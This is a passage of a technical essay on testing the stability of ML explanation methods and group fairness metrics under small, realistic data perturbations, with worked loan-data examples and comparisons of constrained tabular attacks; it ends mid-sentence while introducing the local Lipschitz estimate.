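# Testing the stability of explanation methods and fairness metrics with small input changes

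## Attributions, fairness metrics and why small changes should not upset them

Stability testing, in machine learning, is the practice of changing a model's data slightly and measuring how much the numbers computed from the model change. The numbers considered here are attributions and group fairness metrics. An attribution lists how much each input feature contributed to one output of the model. A bank might use one to tell a refused applicant that debt counted most against the application. A group fairness metric compares the model's decisions or errors between groups of people, and an auditor might use one to judge whether the bank treats women and men alike. Both are computed from data that contain typing errors, rounding and gaps, and both can change greatly when the data change by no more than such flaws would cause.

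A model, for this purpose, is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. If the model sorts inputs into classes, $f(x)$ is the score of one chosen class. An explanation method is a procedure that takes the model and the input and produces an attribution $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, stress that additive methods compare the input with a reference point, or baseline, $x'$, even where their users never mention one. It might be an all-black image or the average applicant. Most of these methods aim at completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

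$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

### What five explanation methods compute

The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes a little and the others stay put:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient to draw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter for a given class. A gradient describes only how the output changes very near the input, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with a single feature, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the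 feature gets no credit, although nothing else could have changed the output.

Integrated gradients, their remedy, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of zero, the feature now gets its full credit of 1. The method satisfies completeness, and software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. However, the attributions depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where each feature gets half the credit if the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but the second feature gets all of it if the baseline is $(1, 0)$.

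SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. Reveal them one at a time, in some order, and credit each with the change in the model's expected output when its value becomes known; then average over all possible orders. If $N$ is the full set of features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in the subset $S$ are known, this comes to

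$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, and above about 20 features the exact sum is generally impractical to compute. Fast exact algorithms exist for models built from decision trees. For other models, the software usually estimates the sum by sampling, so two runs on the same input can return different attributions. A tester has to know the size of this repeat-run variation before blaming a difference in attributions on a change in the data.

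LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate random variants of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and record the model's output for each. They then fit a simple linear model $g$ by choosing the coefficients that minimise

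$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x, z)^2 / \sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros showing which parts of the input it keeps, and $D$ is a distance, so variants closer to the original count for more. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution, usually with a limit on how many can be nonzero. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights, but the draws are still random, so LIME's results also vary between runs.

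Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is for convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of activations known as feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each feature map $A^k$, and use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

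The ReLU discards regions that count against the class, leaving a coarse heat map of 14 by 14 cells for the networks used in the paper. Software then stretches this map over the picture. The resulting map does not satisfy completeness at the level of pixels.

Attribution methods can disagree even when each works correctly. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, a zero baseline and the input $(1, 3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first feature, while the Shapley average credits half to each. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement is different from instability, so a stability test must keep the method, its baseline and its settings fixed and change only the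 data.

### Group fairness metrics

Let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the model selects a person, for a loan or an interview, and let $Y = 1$ mean that the person does in fact repay or is in fact qualified. $A$ is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is a concern. The demographic parity difference, in the form given by Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to an open-source toolkit, is the gap between the highest and the lowest selection rate:

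$$\max_a \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a) - \min_a \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a)$$

It takes no account of whether the selections were correct. A bank could lend to careful borrowers in one group and to people picked at random in another, at equal rates, and score a perfect zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds instead, which for two groups requires

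$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

With $y = 1$ this equates the true positive rates, the share of qualified people whom the model selects. With $y = 0$ it equates the false positive rates, the share of unqualified people whom it selects. Their weaker condition, equal opportunity, keeps only the first half: people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates:

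$$\max_a \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a, Y = 1) - \min_a \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = a, Y = 1)$$

Equalized odds requires two rates to be equal across groups, so expressing it as a single number requires a rule for summarizing the two gaps. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* uses the larger gap. *FairBalance* (2021) describes the average odds difference, which is the mean of the two. If the gaps keep their signs, a positive one and a negative one can cancel, so a mean of zero does not by itself establish equalized odds.

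Fairlearn illustrates its functions on 18 invented records in three groups. Counting them up gives these rates:

| Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| b | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 |
| c | 4 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

The demographic parity difference is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the equal opportunity difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The equalized odds difference is 1.0 by Fairlearn's convention, which is the worst possible score.

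Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Fairness Through Awareness*, requires that similar people receive similar predictions. *FairExpand* (2025) writes this as $D'(f(x_i), f(x_j)) \le L \cdot D(x_i, x_j)$, where $D$ measures how different two people are, $D'$ measures how different their predictions are, and $L$ is a constant.

### The case for stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, want explanation methods to meet a condition very close to that inequality, with attributions in place of predictions. They require it only near each input, because nobody expects two very different applicants to get the same explanation. They offer two arguments for this condition.

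The first is about what an explanation means. An explanation of a prediction is a claim about how the model behaves around that input, so a valid one should stay roughly the same for nearby inputs. A refused applicant who is told that debt was the main reason will assume this is also true of people with similar debt and income. If rounding the applicant's income to the nearest hundred makes length of employment the main reason instead, the bank's explanation applied only to the applicant's exact figures.

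Their second argument is that people use the coefficients of a local explanation to predict what the model would output if, for example, the debt were a little lower. That only works if the coefficients are still about the same after the change.

The one-feature model shows both failures. When $x$ moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the output rises only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient falls from 1 to 0. Someone at $x = 0.99$ who used the gradient to forecast the effect of adding 0.5 would expect an output of 1.49 and get 1. The integrated gradients attribution from a zero baseline changes only from 0.99 to 1.

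The second argument suits some methods better than others. Gradients are slopes, and LIME's coefficients are slopes with respect to on-off features, so it is natural to use both for forecasting. SHAP values and integrated gradients are shares of credit relative to a baseline. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is $w_i (x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, which changes whenever $x_i$ does, even though the model behaves the same way everywhere. Taken literally, "roughly constant" is therefore too strict for such methods. A small change in the input should instead produce a proportionately small change in the attribution.

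The perturbation, the deliberate change that the tester makes, must also meet a condition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have in mind prediction-preserving perturbations, which are too slight to alter the prediction much. Where completeness holds, this condition is needed because the contributions must add up, so if $f(x)$ jumps, they must jump with it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that most of the popular methods they tried fell short on stability even under this condition, but they conceded that how much stability to expect is debatable when the model itself is erratic.

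The parallel argument for fairness metrics is that a verdict on a whole system should not depend on a handful of records, yet in Fairlearn's example it depends on one. Group b has a single unqualified member, whom the model turned down. If the model had selected that person, the group's false positive rate would have risen from 0 to 1 and the equalized odds difference would have fallen from 1.0 to about 0.33. If the model had instead turned down any one of the three people it selected in group a, all three groups would have had a selection rate of one half, and the demographic parity difference would have been zero.

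An audit of eighteen records is an exaggerated example. Hardt and colleagues set the problem aside, arguing that a sample gives very accurate estimates of the relevant rates when groups and outcomes are reasonably well balanced. That is reasonable for a large lender comparing women with men, but much less so for an auditor who splits applicants by sex, age and region at once. According to Fairlearn, chance alone can produce a gap in such small subgroups. The metric is then still correct for the records supplied, but it would be a mistake to read it as a finding about the system.

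Hall, Gill and Meng (2018), who were building interpretability software at H2O.ai, turned this idea into a practical test in O'Reilly's *Testing machine learning explanation techniques*. They argue that minor changes in the input should not drastically change a trustworthy explanation, and recommend perturbing the inputs automatically and checking whether the explanation values move by more than a set threshold. Their motive was practical, because lenders typically have to give refused applicants reasons in terms of the original variables, one at a time. These reasons are approximate because the model combines and recombines the variables. Hall, Gill and Meng also advise using several explanation methods and checking whether the results agree.

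The rule is easy to automate, but the post doesn't specify the size of the perturbation or the threshold, so the tester has to make those two hard decisions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that no single value is right for every application, and they use their scores only to compare methods.

The terms in this literature are inconsistent. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, complain about this in a footnote and choose "robustness" for when the model stays fixed and "stability" for when retraining changes it. Hall and colleagues had already used "stability" for the fixed case. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, uses "robustness" to cover both stability and the number of samples a method needs. "Sensitivity" is even more confusing, since many people use it for a fault, while Sundararajan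 and colleagues use it for the desirable property of always giving some credit to a feature that changes the prediction.

From here on, stability means that small changes in the data cause only small changes in an attribution or a fairness value, whether or not the model is retrained. "Sensitivity" appears only in the term "sensitivity parameter", a number the tester sets to specify how wrong the data may be. Faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model does, is a separate property. A method that returned the same attributions for every input would be perfectly stable but useless as an explanation.

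### Average-case and worst-case tests

Suppose the tester has settled on a set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations. An average-case test draws $n$ of them at random and reports the typical effect. A worst-case test, also known as an adversarial test, searches $\Delta$ for the perturbation with the largest effect. For an attribution the two quantities are

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x + \delta_j) - \phi(x) \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \lVert \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x) \rVert$$

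Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to images of handwritten digits. They also ran an optimiser to find the nearby image whose attribution differed most from the original's, relative to the distance between the two images.

Fairlearn's 18 records are few enough to compute both the average and largest changes exactly. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all reversals of a single decision. Seven of the 18 reversals leave the demographic parity difference at 0.25, and the average change over all 18 is 0.11. The largest change is 0.25: three reversals reduce the difference to 0, and one doubles it to 0.5. An auditor who reported only the average would miss that reversing a single decision can eliminate the disparity.

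The average is still the right figure for a bank that wants to know how often ordinary mistakes, such as typing errors, will alter its explanations, and the bank should estimate it by sampling such mistakes. The worst case matters when somebody has a motive to pick the perturbation, such as a firm hoping to pass an audit, or when one badly wrong explanation would be serious in itself. Random draws are a poor way to find the worst case. If one allowed perturbation in a thousand overturns an attribution, a hundred draws will miss it about nine times in ten. A search is better at finding such perturbations, but it may return a combination of values that no real applicant would have. The tester can only rule that out by choosing carefully which perturbations to include in $\Delta$.

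## Choosing the changes to make to the input

A tester who wants to know whether an attribution is stable has to decide how far the input may move, which rules the changed record must obey, and how closely the prediction must stay where it was. Written as a set of allowed perturbations, this is

$$\Delta(x) = \{\,\delta : \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon,\quad x + \delta \models \Omega,\quad |f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le \tau \,\}$$

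Here $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed, $\Omega$ is the list of logical constraints, $\models$ means "obeys", and $\tau$ is the tolerance on the prediction. The first two conditions come from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), which is about small changes to a record that make a model misclassify it. Most research on realistic changes to tabular data is about such attacks. A test of explanations can use the same distance limit and constraints, but it replaces the attacker's goal of changing the prediction with the condition on $f$, which keeps the prediction nearly the same while the tester checks whether the attribution changes.

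### The kind of change and its size

The perturbation should resemble something that happens to the data. For photographs, this could be sensor noise or detail lost in compression, and for text, a typing error or a synonym. For tables, the usual candidates are rounding, measurement error and mistyped entries. Synonyms are risky because they can change the meaning, as when "a cheap trick" becomes "an inexpensive trick". Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* that attacks based on synonyms simply assume the meaning is preserved.

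When the test imitates rounding, the rounding sets the size of the change. If a bank records incomes to the nearest hundred, the true figure can be up to 50 higher or lower, so a limit of 50 is easy to defend. Without a natural limit like this, the tester has to scale the change to the spread of each feature, because a change of 50 is trivial for income but far too large for age. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a system for attacking models of tabular data, divides each change $\delta_i$ by the feature's range $R_i$ and requires $\max_i |\delta_i / R_i| \le \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ set to 1/30. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, uses 0.01 times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values.

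These two rules can produce very different changes. Suppose incomes run from 10,000 to 610,000, but the middle half of applicants earn between 30,000 and 60,000. One thirtieth of the range is 20,000, which is half the income of someone earning 40,000, while one hundredth of the interquartile range is 300. A few very rich applicants can inflate the range, so the interquartile range is usually the safer choice.

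Limits on the size of input changes taken from research on attacks are often too generous for testing stability. *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, ICML 2026) rescales features to run from 0 to 1 and then allows a distance of 0.5. A single feature could therefore move across half its range, and the explanation would be expected to change after a move that large.

Distance measures the size of a change least well when the feature is a category. Software often stores a category as a one-hot code, a row of 0s with a 1 marking the category that applies. Adding noise to this code might make an applicant 0.97 employed and 0.03 unemployed, which describes no real person. Switching the whole category avoids this problem, but then a switch from employed to self-employed covers the same distance as one from employed to unemployed. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for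 Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, uses the switch to unemployed as its example. The switch alters only one feature, but it makes the applicant a worse risk, and a lender would be right to respond. A tester can hold categories fixed or list by hand the switches that a clerk could plausibly make by mistake.

### Four kinds of constraint

Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, divide the rules for a changed record into four kinds. For a loan application they might look like this:

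| Kind | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Which features may change | The application number stays fixed |
| Boundary | The lowest and highest values | Age lies between 18 and 100 |
| Type | Continuous number, whole number or category | Age is a whole number |
| Relation | How features must fit together | Years employed is less than age |

Relations take the most work to write down, and researchers leave them out most often. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues examined, 28 handled relations, 33 handled mutability, and 38 handled boundaries and types (counted together). Only 13 handled all of these.

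Relations can be complicated. In the Lending Club loan data that Simonetto and colleagues used in 2021, there are ten of them, seven of which are nonlinear. One ties the monthly instalment $I$ to the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

$$I = \frac{L \, R \, (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If a tester raises the loan amount by 2% but leaves the instalment unchanged, the instalment no longer matches the amount, term and rate, so no bank could have issued the loan.

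The constraints on boundaries, types and relations used in attacks also apply to tests of attributions, but the mutability constraint does not, because in attack research it describes what the attacker can change. An applicant cannot change their date of birth, but a clerk can mistype it, so a test for data errors should let it vary. The test should also let values move in both directions. *GradCFA* (2026) describes a method for counterfactual explanations, which show people how their data would have to differ for the decision to change. The method lets users specify that a feature may only increase, which makes sense for age if the explanation is meant as advice, but typing errors can raise or lower a value. Protected attributes should normally stay fixed, because changing someone's recorded sex tests individual fairness instead.

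### A loan applicant

Consider an applicant aged 30 who has been employed for 8 years, earns 40,000 and asks for 10,000. The model also receives the ratio of loan to income, which is 0.25. Suppose a tester raises the income by 2% and recomputes the ratio, while a careless tester adds independent noise of up to 2% to every column:

| Feature | Original | Income raised, ratio recomputed | Independent noise |
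|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 30 | 30 | 30.4 |
| Years employed | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Income | 40,000 | 40,800 | 40,800 |
| Loan | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Loan-to-income ratio | 0.25 | 0.2451 | 0.2525 |

The careless tester's record is impossible. The age is not a whole number, and 9,900 divided by 40,800 is 0.2426 rather than 0.2525. This mistake is easy to miss because each column looks fine on its own once the age is rounded.

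It matters because the training data cannot tell the model what to do with such a record. Take any model $f$ and add a term:

$$g(x) = f(x) + c \left( \text{ratio} - \frac{\text{loan}}{\text{income}} \right)$$

The bracket is zero for every possible applicant, so $f$ and $g$ give the same predictions on all real data whatever the value of $c$. But on the careless tester's record, with $c = 10$, the output of $g$ is higher by about 0.1. A test on impossible records may therefore measure behavior of the fitted model that never affects a real decision.

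Even with careful perturbations, the model may still be run on impossible records, because some explanation methods create their own. For example, integrated gradients follows a path from a baseline to the applicant's record. Halfway along the path from a baseline of zero, the applicant has an income of 20,000, a loan of 5,000 and a loan-to-income ratio of 0.125, although the correct ratio is still 0.25. If this makes the attribution unstable, the explanation method is at fault and the test should reveal it. Impossible records added by the tester make that fault harder to detect.

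### Rejection, repair, penalties and recomputation

The simplest way to enforce constraints is rejection, which means generating candidates at random and discarding those that break a rule. This works well for inequalities. For example, years of employment can't exceed age, and few small changes to the record of a 30-year-old applicant with 8 years of employment would break that rule. Rejection fails for equations, because independent noise will almost never produce values that satisfy one.

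Another option is to let the software generate changes without checking the rules, then repair the result with a solver, a program that looks for nearby values satisfying all the rules. A third is to add a penalty for each violation, which steers an optimiser searching for a damaging change back towards valid records. The penalty is $\max(0, a - b)$ for a rule $a \le b$ and $|a - b|$ for a rule $a = b$. The careless tester's ratio would get a penalty of 0.0099.

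Simonetto and colleagues compared these approaches in 2021 by attacking neural networks that screen loans and detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. They started from a standard attack that follows the model's gradient. The table gives the percentage of records for which each version succeeded:

| Method | Loans: obeys the rules | Loans: fools the model | Loans: does both | Botnets: does both |
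|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, no constraints | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient attack with penalties | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Genetic search with penalties | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 |

On the botnet data, the attack without constraints fooled the model every time, but never with a valid record. Someone who had not checked the rules would have reported that the model failed completely, based on traffic that could not exist. The solver made all of those records valid, but then none of them fooled the model. Penalties did better on the loan data but failed on the botnet data, which the paper attributes to the 360 relations pulling the gradient in conflicting directions. The genetic search, which breeds new candidates from the best of the previous ones, succeeded on nearly every record in both datasets. The last row therefore shows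 that valid damaging records existed and that the other methods missed them.

Recomputation is often the most useful approach for testing attributions. The tester perturbs only the raw entries and calculates the other features from them. The 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues includes a similar step, in which the software applies any rule of the form "this feature equals that formula" by overwriting the feature with the formula's value. In the loan example, income and loan are raw entries and the ratio is derived, so the tester perturbs only income and loan, then recalculates the ratio.

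In an average-case test, a tester can sensibly recompute any value that has a formula and reject candidates that break the remaining rules. Penalties are of little use in this test because random sampling has no optimiser to steer, but they are valuable in a worst-case search. After any repair or recomputation, the tester has to check the distance and the prediction again, since both may have changed.

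The tester also has to decide how to count invalid candidates. In the 2024 experiments, an invalid record counted as a failed attack, which prevents the attack from looking better than it is. In a stability test, the same rule would count an invalid candidate as no change in the attribution, so a tester could make any explanation method look stable by generating enough invalid candidates. It is better to leave them out of the average and report how many there were.

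### Learning the rules from data

Writing all the rules by hand requires someone who knows the data well. Ben-Tov and colleagues extract them automatically, in the form of denial constraints, which are lists of conditions that can never all hold for a pair of records. One that would suit the loan data is

$$\neg\big(\text{loan} = \text{loan}' \;\wedge\; \text{income} > \text{income}' \;\wedge\; \text{ratio} \ge \text{ratio}'\big)$$

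If two people want the same loan, the one who earns more must have the lower loan-to-income ratio. The software checks a perturbed record against this rule by comparing it with records from the training data. Suppose the original applicant earns 40,000 and wants a loan of 10,000, which gives a ratio of 0.25. The perturbed record has an income of 40,800 and a ratio of 0.2475, when the ratio should be 0.2451. It passes the comparison with the original applicant because its income is higher and its ratio is lower. It fails the comparison with someone who earns 40,500 and has a ratio of 0.2469, because its ratio should be lower than theirs. The rule's precision therefore depends on how many similar people are in the data.

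Real data contain mistakes, so CaFA accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the training data violate it. It then ranks the rules and keeps the best. Ben-Tov and colleagues evaluated the result on data from a bank's marketing campaign. They measured how many real records passed all the rules, and how many records the rules caught after the researchers had deliberately broken them:

| Rules kept | Real records that pass | Broken records caught |
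|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The researchers chose the set of 5,000 as the best compromise, but it excludes more than a tenth of real customers and lets through a quarter of the broken records. The excluded customers are a particular worry when testing explanations, because they are likely to be unusual. One rule the researchers took as true for this dataset is that students are single and at most 35 years old. That holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 is possible, and her explanation should be stable too. I would treat mined rules as suggestions for a human to review.

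Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to turn the changes proposed by their attack into working web pages, using 11 real phishing sites, and succeeded for up to about 55% of the sites. Adding the mined rules did not improve on changing as few features as possible, because the rules did not capture subtle dependencies between different proportions of links. Changing few features is also an easy precaution in a stability test, because fewer altered entries leave fewer ways for a record to become inconsistent.

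Some dependencies have no exact formula. Tax bracket depends on income in a known way, but spending depends on it only loosely. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, use regression models to adjust the dependent features after each change. Zhou and colleagues go further and learn a directed graph of which features depend on which, together with several neural networks that predict each feature from its "parents" in the graph. A change then spreads through the graph like a ripple:

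$$\delta_j = \nu_j + \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big( \hat{f}_j^{(m)}(\tilde{x}_{\text{parents}}) - \hat{f}_j^{(m)}(x_{\text{parents}}) \Big)$$

Here $\nu_j$ is the change made directly to feature $j$, $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed record, and the sum averages the changes in feature $j$ that the $M$ networks predict from the changes to its parents. In the loan example, if the networks had learned the ratio's formula perfectly, a rise in income to 40,800 would lower the ratio by 0.0049 without any direct change to it. Because this equation adds a difference between two predictions, it preserves what is unusual about a person. Someone who spends much less than most people with their income will still do so after the change. Inserting the predicted spending itself would make their spending typical for their income.

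The method also limits how much less probable the record may become under the learned model. In terms of the negative log-likelihood, the condition is

$$-\log p(x + \delta) + \log p(x) \le \gamma$$

Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial data where they knew the true equations. In a chain of four features, each depending on earlier ones, the average deviation from those equations was 0.14 for their method, 0.80 for CaFA and 1.59 for the 2024 gradient attack. When they reversed arrows in the graph, the deviation rose as high as 9.2 in one of the artificial datasets, yet their method still fooled the model most of the time. Changing the model's output is therefore not evidence that the graph is right, and the same would be true of changing an attribution.

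Whether to use causal propagation depends on what is being tested. A test of how the bank would explain its decision to a slightly richer applicant should change spending along with income. A test of what happens when a clerk mistypes the income should change only the income and the columns that software calculates from it, because the applicant's spending is the same as before. The exact formulas for those columns are enough for errors of this kind.

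A changed record can satisfy every known rule and still be unlike any real record in the data. *GradCFA* measures this by the distance to the nearest real records. Zhou and colleagues instead trained an anomaly detector on normal records and measured the share of successful attacks it flagged. It flagged 10.3% of their own method's successful attacks on the loan data and 52.9% on the botnet data, compared with 21.3% and 73.7% for CaFA. Itzhakev and colleagues argue for comparing each changed record only with real records of the class the model predicts for it, since a record may look ordinary overall but unusual for its class. This is easy to do in a stability test, where the predicted class normally stays the same.

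### The filter on predictions

The remaining choice is $\tau$, the tolerance on the prediction. Requiring only that the predicted class stay the same is too weak. If a model accepts applicants who score above 0.5, an applicant's score could rise from 0.51 to 0.99 without changing the decision, and a change in the attribution would be justified. Researchers testing explanations of images in 2026 also kept only perturbations that left the prediction unchanged, but Tolay's study adds a limit on the model's confidence and reports the procedure in unusual detail.

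The task was to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic on networks of connected household and industrial devices, using 39 features. Tolay compared a single decision tree, a random forest, which averages many trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The attributions came from TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree models. The test went as follows:

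1. Select 100 records, half of them attacks.
2. Add noise to nine continuous traffic statistics, scaled to 0.01 times each one's interquartile range. Leave flags, protocols and counts alone.
3. Move any value outside the 0.5th to 99.5th percentile back to the limit, and allow no negative values.
4. Generate ten candidates per record. Accept a candidate if the predicted class is the same and the model's confidence that the traffic is an attack has changed by at most 0.05.
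5. Keep at most five accepted candidates per record, and compare their attributions with the original.

Tolay then repeated the test with half the noise and again with twice the noise. The table shows the overlap between the five most important features before and after the change, where 1 means all five are the same and 0.667 means four of the five are the same. It also shows the change in the attribution, as a normalised sum of absolute differences. Both measures are averages over records.

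| Model | Overlap at 0.005 | Overlap at 0.01 | Overlap at 0.02 | Change at 0.005 | Change at 0.01 | Change at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.913 | 0.866 | 0.822 | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.203 |
| Random forest | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.859 | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| XGBoost | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.749 | 0.168 | 0.189 | 0.216 |

At the middle noise level, rank correlations and cosine similarities between the attributions averaged above 0.95 for all three models, so the overall pattern remained stable even where the top five did not. Attributions changed more for attacks than for harmless traffic (an average of 0.279 versus 0.046 for the decision tree). Tolay got identical results from a second run at the middle noise level, which rules out variation between runs as an explanation.

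Cutting the noise by three quarters, from 0.02 to 0.005, reduced the average change for XGBoost by only 22%.

One reason to be careful with the comparison between models is that the procedure does not keep the nine statistics consistent with each other. They include the minimum, average and maximum, as well as the standard deviation and the variance. The variance is normally the square of the standard deviation, so adding independent noise to both will produce impossible traffic. Tolay acknowledges that the perturbations do not fully simulate network traffic, but recomputing the variance would have been an easy improvement.

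The other reason is that the filter may have been looser for XGBoost than for the other models. By default, TreeSHAP explains XGBoost's output in log-odds, $\log(p / (1-p))$, while the filter applies to the probability $p$. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 passes the filter, but the log-odds rise from 2.94 to 4.60, and the total of the contributions must rise by the same amount. If the stability test used the default output, some of XGBoost's apparent instability comes from changes in the prediction. The filter should apply to the quantity that the attribution explains.

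Filters also discard the cases where the model is most erratic. With five comparisons for each of 100 records, each model could have had 500, but the decision tree ended up with 480, the random forest with 471 and XGBoost with 463. For one record under the random forest and two under XGBoost, none of the ten candidates was acceptable, even though the noise was only a hundredth of the interquartile range. The averages leave out those records entirely, although they are the ones whose explanations an analyst has most reason to doubt.

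Counting every missing comparison as an overlap of zero gives a lower bound on the average overlap. At the middle noise level, the average over all 500 comparisons would then be 0.836 for the decision tree, 0.833 for the random forest and 0.724 for XGBoost. XGBoost still has the lowest overlap, but the random forest loses its narrow lead over the decision tree. Anyone who uses a filter should therefore publish the number of rejected candidates beside the stability score and list the records for which no candidate passed.

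## Measuring how far an attribution has moved

After changing a record and recomputing its attribution, the tester needs a measure of the difference between the two attributions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Even measures meant only for stability can lead to opposite conclusions about the same change.

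A gradient attribution can move from one feature to another even when the prediction barely changes. Let $f(a, b) = \max(2a, 3b)$, and move the input from (1.50, 1.01) to (1.52, 1.00). The output goes from 3.03 to 3.04, so the perturbation preserves the prediction by almost any standard. The gradient is (0, 3) at the first point, where $3b$ is larger, and (2, 0) at the second, where $2a$ is larger, and both gradients are correct.

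The Shapley values here use a baseline of zero. At the first point, $a$ alone gives an output of 3.00, $b$ alone gives 3.03, and both together give 3.03. Feature $a$ therefore adds 3.00 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 1.50. Feature $b$ adds 3.03 if it comes first and 0.03 if it comes second, an average of 1.53. The same calculation at the second point gives 1.54 for $a$ and 1.50 for $b$.

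| | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution before | (0, 3) | (1.50, 1.53) |
| Attribution after | (2, 0) | (1.54, 1.50) |
| Distance between the two | 3.61 | 0.05 |
| That distance divided by the distance the input moved | 161 | 2.2 |
| Cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) | 0 | 0.9997 |
| Rank correlation (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) | −1 | −1 |
| Same top feature? | No | No |

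The Shapley values hardly moved and the gradient changed completely when measured by the distance, the ratio and the cosine similarity. The two methods did equally badly on the other two measures. A bank that tells applicants only the main reason for a decision would give a different reason after the change, whichever method it used.

### Ratios and distances

The ratio in the table is the basis of the local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed. The estimate is the largest such ratio for any input within a distance $\epsilon$:

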